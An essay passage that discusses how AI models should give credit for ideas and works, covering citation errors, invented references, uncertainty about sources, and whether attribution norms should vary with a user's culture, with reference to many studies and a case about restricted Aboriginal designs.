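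The fully cited answer is the easiest to check, at least if its citations are right. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the best model's cited pages supported its claims 77% of the time. If each of the four citations here had a 77% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 35% of the time. A model would probably do better on such simple claims, but each extra citation still adds a chance of error.

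More citations don't make the answer fairer either. The answer credits the magazine for something every car buyer knows and the textbook for a step in Akerlof's argument. Even if each citation supports its sentence, readers could still get the wrong idea of who worked out what.

For this question, the version with one credit is best. Citing every claim makes more sense in a medical summary or a legal memo, where a mistake could do real harm and the reader needs to check each point. Those citations mainly provide evidence, so the model should still say whose idea is whose.

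### When the source is uncertain

An invented citation creates false credit and wastes the time of a user who goes looking for the paper. If the model isn't sure of a source, it should give only as much detail as it can support. For the question about cars, it could choose among these answers:

- If it has found the paper, it can give the author, title and year.
- If it is confident about the author but not the details, it can write "George Akerlof is known for this argument" and leave out the title.
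- If it knows only the field, it can write "economists call this adverse selection".
- If it knows only that the idea isn't new, it can write "this is an established argument, but I don't know who first made it".

If a model isn't sure who came up with an idea, crediting a school of thought is safer than naming a person, because no individual gets credit they didn't earn. But the school can also be wrong, and naming only the school can leave out a person who deserved credit. A model with a search tool should therefore look for the author before attributing an idea to "economists".

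The model should also say which detail it is unsure of. If it writes "I'm confident this is Akerlof's argument, but please check the year," the user knows what to verify. A general warning under every answer that AI can make mistakes gives almost no help with this. Newsroom America reports that honesty under the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, which supports the more specific approach.

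If a user asks for five references and the model can support only three, it should supply three and explain why. This will disappoint some users, but Topaz and colleagues found that the model with the fewest invented references often declined to give any.

Users can also supply a doubtful attribution, for example by crediting an inspiring sentence in a speech to Albert Einstein. If the model can't find a reliable source, it should say so before the speech is finished, because Einstein may never have written the sentence. It could suggest calling it "a saying often attributed to Einstein".

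### Can intuitions justify these defaults?

Surveys about copying measure what people think is wrong, which may differ from what is wrong. The American public is often mistaken about the purpose of copyright, and study participants judged the same imitation more harshly when they thought a machine had made it.

Plagiarism gives readers false beliefs about whom to hire, trust and learn from, which would be harmful even if nobody felt angry about it. The surveys strengthen the case against false credit by showing what readers assume when they see a name on a poem. A strict rule based only on people's dislike of AI would be much harder to defend, which is one reason for a fairly permissive default on imitating style.

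Public opinion also matters because these defaults affect so many people. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Asking people what they consider fair is one way to let them help shape it. It can't be the only way, because most Americans will never have a garden song they want to keep within the family, and a majority may have little reason to care about a small group's interests.

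Another objection is that the experiments are about people who want a reputation, such as Sarah and Mark the businessman, so it may seem strange to hold a model to rules designed for people like them.

But even if a model has no ambition, its users and its developer can receive false credit. The objection is more convincing for a private chat, where nobody signs anything and few users think the model discovered what it explains. This is a good reason to ask the model for only an occasional name there, not a list of references.

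Some authors use a pen name, and some would rather have no public connection with their work. A model should use the name the author published under and should not reveal the person behind it. It can credit "David Silverwind" without telling readers that his real name is David Harris.

The hardest objection to answer is that crediting more people may mostly help those who are already famous. A model names famous people most reliably, so if it credits everyone it can name, well-known authors will get more than their share. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in invented references.

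Leaving out all the names wouldn't solve this, because little-known people have the most to gain from being named. Putting more effort into finding them would be better. A model can explain a famous theory from memory, but it should search for who came up with a recent or specialised idea, especially if the user plans to publish.

Developers could also measure the problem by collecting a few hundred ideas that a little-known person published and a famous person later popularised, asking a model to explain each one, and counting how often it names each person. If it usually names only the populariser, its default gives false credit, and the developer should have it search before naming anyone for an idea of this kind.

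## Should a model's treatment of credit change with the user's culture?

A model should decide how to give credit based on the kind of text, its readers and the user's wishes, but it should hardly ever leave out a name because it has guessed the user's nationality. The known differences between countries are too small to justify that, and the person who would lose the credit may live in another country.

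### Four policies

Suppose a user writing in Japanese asks for a paragraph on why nearly new cars are so cheap, and the model uses George Akerlof's argument. A developer could choose among four policies on whether the model should name him.

The simplest policy is one rule for everyone. Authors then get the same treatment in every language, and a developer can easily test whether the model follows the rule. Equal treatment doesn't happen automatically. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, all now outdated, for the lyrics of popular songs. GPT-3.5-Turbo refused 94% of requests in English for English songs, but only 28% of requests in Chinese for Chinese songs. GPT-4o refused all requests of both kinds, so the unequal treatment was avoidable.

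The second policy is to adapt to the genre and institution. A thesis needs a full reference to Akerlof, a sermon might mention "an economist called George Akerlof", and a message to a family group chat usually doesn't need to mention him. The best argument for this policy is that readers' assumptions depend on what they are reading. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that expectations about attribution differ between areas of life and change over time, as academics come to treat more of their field as common knowledge. Institutions also often write down their rules, so a model can look them up.

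Under the third policy, the model does what the user asks. Users usually know their readers better than the model does, and this user can explain that the paragraph is for an American journal. But Akerlof is the one who loses out if his name is omitted, and the user may even benefit.

The fourth policy is to adapt to a nationality that the model infers from the user's language, name or location. People rarely think to explain customs they take for granted, so a model that relies on instructions may miss them. A single rule may also reflect one country's custom. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models rate how appropriate everyday behaviour was without naming a society. Three models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the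 United States was second closest.

The first three policies work well together. A model can start with a general default, adjust it for the genre and then follow the user's instructions. The fourth is harder to justify, because whether an author gets credit would depend on a guess about the user's background.

### When is it better to leave the credit out?

When it's unclear whether the audience wants attribution, a model can add a credit line that nobody wanted or leave out one that readers expected. Let *p* be the chance that the audience prefers no attribution, *u* the harm from an unwanted credit line and *m* the harm from a missing one.

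Giving credit is a mistake only if the audience prefers none, so its expected cost is *p* × *u*. Leaving credit out is a mistake only if the audience wanted it, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *m*. Leaving it out is therefore better only if *pu* is greater than (1 − *p*)*m*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *u*)

| Cost of a missing credit line, compared with an unwanted one | Leave credit out only if *p* is above |
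|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 9% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either harm. In most serious writing, though, I expect a missing credit to do much more harm than an unwanted one. A reader can skip an unwanted name in a second, but a student who leaves out a needed one can be charged with misconduct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 English-language writing guides in *Education on plagiarism*, and several of the guides advise writers to cite a source when in doubt.

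None of the cross-cultural studies measured *p* directly. The closest figures come from Yi and colleagues' survey of biomedical researchers, in which about 34% of those in China and 33% of those in Europe did not consider it plagiarism to use a published idea without credit. Some of them might still prefer to see the name, but even if they all preferred no attribution, *p* would only equal those percentages, far below 91%.

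At 34%, leaving out the credit would make sense only if a missing credit line did at most about half as much harm as an unwanted one. That could be true of a wedding toast because of the kind of speech it is, not because of the couple's nationality. Knowing a user's country helps only if it can move *p* across the threshold, and a one-point difference will almost never do that.

### Models already change who gets credit

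There seems to be no study of whether models adapt their judgments of plagiarism or their citation advice to a user's culture. But researchers have found that the language of a question affects whom models name and how many sources they cite.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries with claimants from different countries. They recorded which claimants the models named in each of about 76,000 answers. The table shows some of the results.

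| Claimant | Invention | Named when asked in the language associated with the claimant | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | 99% (English) | 98% |

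The models usually mentioned that a claim was disputed. Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor, but the figure was 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

Russian speakers may well want to hear about Popov, so adapting to them isn't necessarily harmful. But English speakers are less likely to have heard of him, so they would learn more from seeing his name. Guey and colleagues also point out that users aren't told that the answer they get depends on the language they used. A model could avoid the problem by naming the main claimants in every language. When a question named two rivals, the share of answers that presented only one claimant fell from 11.2% to 3.1%.

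Two other AI models identified the names in each answer. They agreed 98.4% of the time, so I doubt that labeling errors explain the pattern. But nine of the 12 languages are European, so the results may not apply as well to non-European languages.

The number of sources also varies. *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources for questions about mental health in English, but 4.3 for the same questions in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. A third of its answers in Twi cited no sources. There is no reason to think Twi speakers want fewer sources, so it would be a mistake to call this cultural adaptation. Perplexity, another AI product, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in each of the seven languages studied.

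When models cite sources, they often favour English ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although many of the questions were about news in other languages. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of the citations, while the most-cited Russian-language outlet received 2.2%. A Russian reporter who broke a story could therefore lose credit to an English summary of it, even when the reader is Russian.

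### Can a model work out what a user's culture expects?

A model using the fourth policy would have to identify the user's culture and then know what people in that culture expect. Current models are much better at identifying the culture than at knowing what its people expect.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested models on conversations with clues to which of ten countries the user came from, such as a French shop or the format of a phone number. The best models identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. But they still often gave measurements in the wrong units unless the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering.

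Units of measurement are an easy case because a country usually has an official system. Customs about credit are harder because they vary within a country, and a user's location may not reveal their culture. For example, a user shopping in Paris might be Brazilian.

Even 80% accuracy in identifying readers' country can be too low to justify leaving out credit. Suppose 95% of readers in one country prefer no attribution, compared with a third of readers elsewhere. If a model is 80% sure that its readers come from that country, *p* is 0.8 × 95% plus 0.2 × 33%, or about 83%, which is below the 91% threshold. If the model were certain, *p* would be 95% and it should leave the credit out, but no study has found such a country.

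Models are much less accurate about what people in each country expect. Eriksson and colleagues compared models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 combinations of behaviours, such as flirting, talking and reading a newspaper, and settings. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey responses did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The average correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

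Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the four models detected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic.

The survey was about manners, and models could predict views on credit better. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in those areas. People have also written a lot about culture and plagiarism, but much of it repeats the disputed claim that Chinese students see nothing wrong with copying. A model could learn that claim in training and apply it to a Chinese user.

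A user's language can also change a model's moral judgments, even when it gives no information about the user's values. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them which language to reason in. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, about twice the effect of changing the language of the dilemma. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refused to help their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

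Such changes might be useful if they brought the model closer to the views of people who speak the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this in 13 smaller models. It compared the models' verdicts with those of people who judged dilemmas in their own languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

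Larger models also respond inconsistently to the user's language. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three of them for advice on personal dilemmas and told them which country the user came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more weight to family and community when the user wrote in the country's language instead of English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, at least one must reflect a wrong inference from the user's language.

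All three models also gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than survey answers from Japan suggest. Jeripity Venkata blames outdated stereotypes in the training data. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because, for example, it pairs advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

Even accurate information about a group can lead a model to misjudge an individual. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models facts about 1,000 real people, such as their age, education and continent, and had the models predict their answers to a survey about values. The facts made five of the models more accurate. But for 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to their group's typical answers than their actual answers were. If the predictions had varied as much as real people do, the figure would have been about 50%.

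"Stereotyping" may be a slightly harsh word for this, because anyone who knows only a person's age and continent will do best by guessing something near the average. The guess becomes a problem when a model treats it as knowledge about the person. When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation with the user instead of a profile, the figure fell to 32.4%, but its predictions also became less accurate than when it had no information about the user. The conversations were about careers and investments, which may reveal little about someone's values. To learn how a user feels about credit, a model should therefore ask or wait for the user to mention it.

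### Whose culture counts?

How a model should treat credit depends on what the audience expects, and the audience may not share the user's culture. A Chinese student at an American university writes for teachers who will apply American rules. If the model tried to be considerate by leaving out citations because the student wrote to it in Chinese, the student could face a misconduct charge.

The author may belong to a third culture. Suppose the author loses *a* whenever the model leaves their name out, whatever the audience prefers. Leaving the name out is then better only if *p* exceeds (*m* + *a*) / (*m* + *u*). If *m* is ten times *u* and *a* is half of *u*, the threshold rises from 91% to about 95%. If *a* is as large as *u*, the threshold reaches 100%, so no audience's preference can justify leaving the name out.

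This fits how people normally think about credit. An audience that doesn't care who wrote a song can't decide for the songwriter that credit doesn't matter. An author who goes uncredited in a toast to 40 wedding guests loses almost nothing, so the audience's wishes can settle the matter. The loss may be much larger in a published article. For authors who prefer not to be named, *a* is zero or even negative.

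A model can reasonably follow the audience's customs on the form of credit while crediting whoever the idea came from. If a community restricts the material, the model should give that community's rules the most weight in deciding whether to reproduce it.

### A sacred design from another country

Suppose a user in Germany wants to sell cushions and asks a model for a design that a Yolngu clan in Australia shows only to people with the right to see it. Neither the user nor the German customers may care about attribution, so *p* could be close to 100%. But the clan would object to the reproduction itself, and crediting the clan on the cushions wouldn't resolve that objection.

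Quimbee's *Milpurrurru and Others v. Indofurn Pty Ltd and Others* describes a similar case from the 1990s, in which an Australian company had carpets made in Vietnam with designs based on Aboriginal art, including images of sacred stories. The company had found the pictures in portfolios from the Australian National Gallery and a government agency. The portfolios identified the art and explained its cultural significance, so the people who copied it could have known what they were copying.

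The model should explain that the design is restricted and decline to reproduce it. It could offer to create a pattern that isn't based on Aboriginal art, or help the user find an Aboriginal artist who licenses designs for sale. The user shouldn't describe the cushions as Aboriginal art if they aren't. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports that a court penalised the company Birubi for this kind of false claim. Birubi had supplied almost 50,000 boomerangs and other objects from Indonesia with labels such as "Authentic Aboriginal Art".

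The user's nationality wouldn't help the model decide. An Australian has no more right to the design than a German does, and a Yolngu user might belong to a different clan. Someone who says they have the clan's permission may be telling the truth, but the model usually can't check. Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, warns in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (2026) that using AI compromises the protocols writers should follow with Indigenous material. According to SBS, one danger she describes is that AI can be wrong about who may tell or illustrate a sacred story.

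Models don't have to refuse everything to do with Indigenous or religious culture. In *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026) object to the assumption that Aboriginal cultures can't adapt to AI. Woolagoodja is a Traditional Owner, someone with inherited responsibility for his people's land and knowledge.

Many sacred images are also public. The Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) were concerned about how AI portrayed their traditions, including whose ideas of beauty it followed and which regional differences it erased. Refusing to draw any Hindu god would not address these concerns. If a user in Sweden asks for a picture of one, the model should find out how a particular Hindu tradition portrays that god and tell the user which tradition it followed.

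### What can vary and what should stay fixed

The form of credit can vary, as it does between a thesis and a sermon, and so can its prominence, from a name in the first sentence to a note at the end.

Cultures can also differ in how much shared learning writers leave uncited. Chinese readers may recognise an unattributed line from Confucius in an essay, but a model that translates the essay for Swedish readers should add his name, or many of them will think the essayist wrote the line.

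In any culture, a model should not falsely claim that someone wrote a work or had an idea, help a user do so, or present an invented source as real. But local customs affect what counts as a false claim. A politician who reads a ghostwritten speech without crediting the writer misleads nobody in a country where everyone knows that politicians' speeches have ghostwriters, but could mislead listeners who expect the politician's own words.

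### Is this a Western standard?

Some people would object that even these two rules impose Western ideas about authorship on everyone else. In Times Higher Education's *Cultural insight can help tackle plagiarism* (2008), Ouyang Huhua, a professor of English at a Chinese university, said, "The notion of plagiarism is alien to Chinese culture". He explained that Chinese writers commonly quote the sages without a reference, and that claiming to have originated an idea could be dangerous in a collective culture.

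However, Ouyang said that "everybody knows who said what" when a writer quotes a sage. If so, the custom is like the unattributed use of Confucian lines that Espinoza describes, and it breaks neither rule.

Historical evidence also counts against his broader claim. The University of Hong Kong's *Understanding Chinese Conceptualisations of “Plagiarism” and Exploring Intertextual Education in Schools* reports that Yongyan Li's team searched a database of Chinese books from antiquity to the early twentieth century and found 2,725 uses of three terms for copying or stealing other people's words and presenting them as one's own. The team concluded that Chinese writers had consistently condemned the practice.

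That is good evidence that the idea of plagiarism is not a recent import, but weaker evidence about how widely people disapproved of it. A search for words that mean something like "stealing" will mostly find people who disapproved, and will miss writers who copied without anyone minding.

Later sources support this. *Chinese attitudes to plagiarism* (Li and Flowerdew, 2023) examines statements from the 1950s and early 1960s in which Chinese journal editors condemned plagiarists. China had little reason to adopt American academic customs at that time. More recently, a book reviewer on the Chinese social network RedNote has been posting passages by contemporary Chinese authors beside nearly identical ones by writers such as Eileen Chang and Gabriel García Márquez. Language Log's *Rampant plagiarism in the Chinese literary world* quotes the novelist Yan Ge, who used to live in China and calls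 plagiarism "a humiliating admission of artistic failure".

The objection is more convincing about the details of citation. Li, Chen and colleagues found that 60 Chinese textbooks on academic writing defined plagiarism much as English ones do, but concentrated on large-scale copying and hardly taught students how to cite a source within a sentence or paragraph. Li reports in *Perspectives on the Issue of Plagiarism in China* that an official document first classed "citation negligence" as a form of plagiarism in May 2019. A model that treated every missing quotation mark as theft would impose a standard that many Chinese writers never learned.

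There is no single Western standard either. *Just how serious an offence is academic plagiarism?* cites a 1992 study in which first-year students at an Italian university gave word-for-word answers without naming a source and considered this "correct and proper". It also quotes a teacher in Central Europe who found that people there widely saw information as common property.

Most of this evidence is about China, with much less on Indigenous peoples or most of Africa. Espinoza's study of ownership doesn't fill that gap. In some of these places, the idea that every work has an individual author could well be a Western assumption. The two rules don't depend on that assumption, since a model can credit a clan, or explain that a song is traditional and that nobody knows who composed it.

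The rule against inventing sources depends less on culture than the rule against false claims of authorship, because nobody in any country can look up a paper that doesn't exist. If researchers found a community where listeners didn't mind being misled about who composed a song, a model could relax the authorship rule for songs that stay within that community. It would still need to name the composer when a song reached people who do mind.
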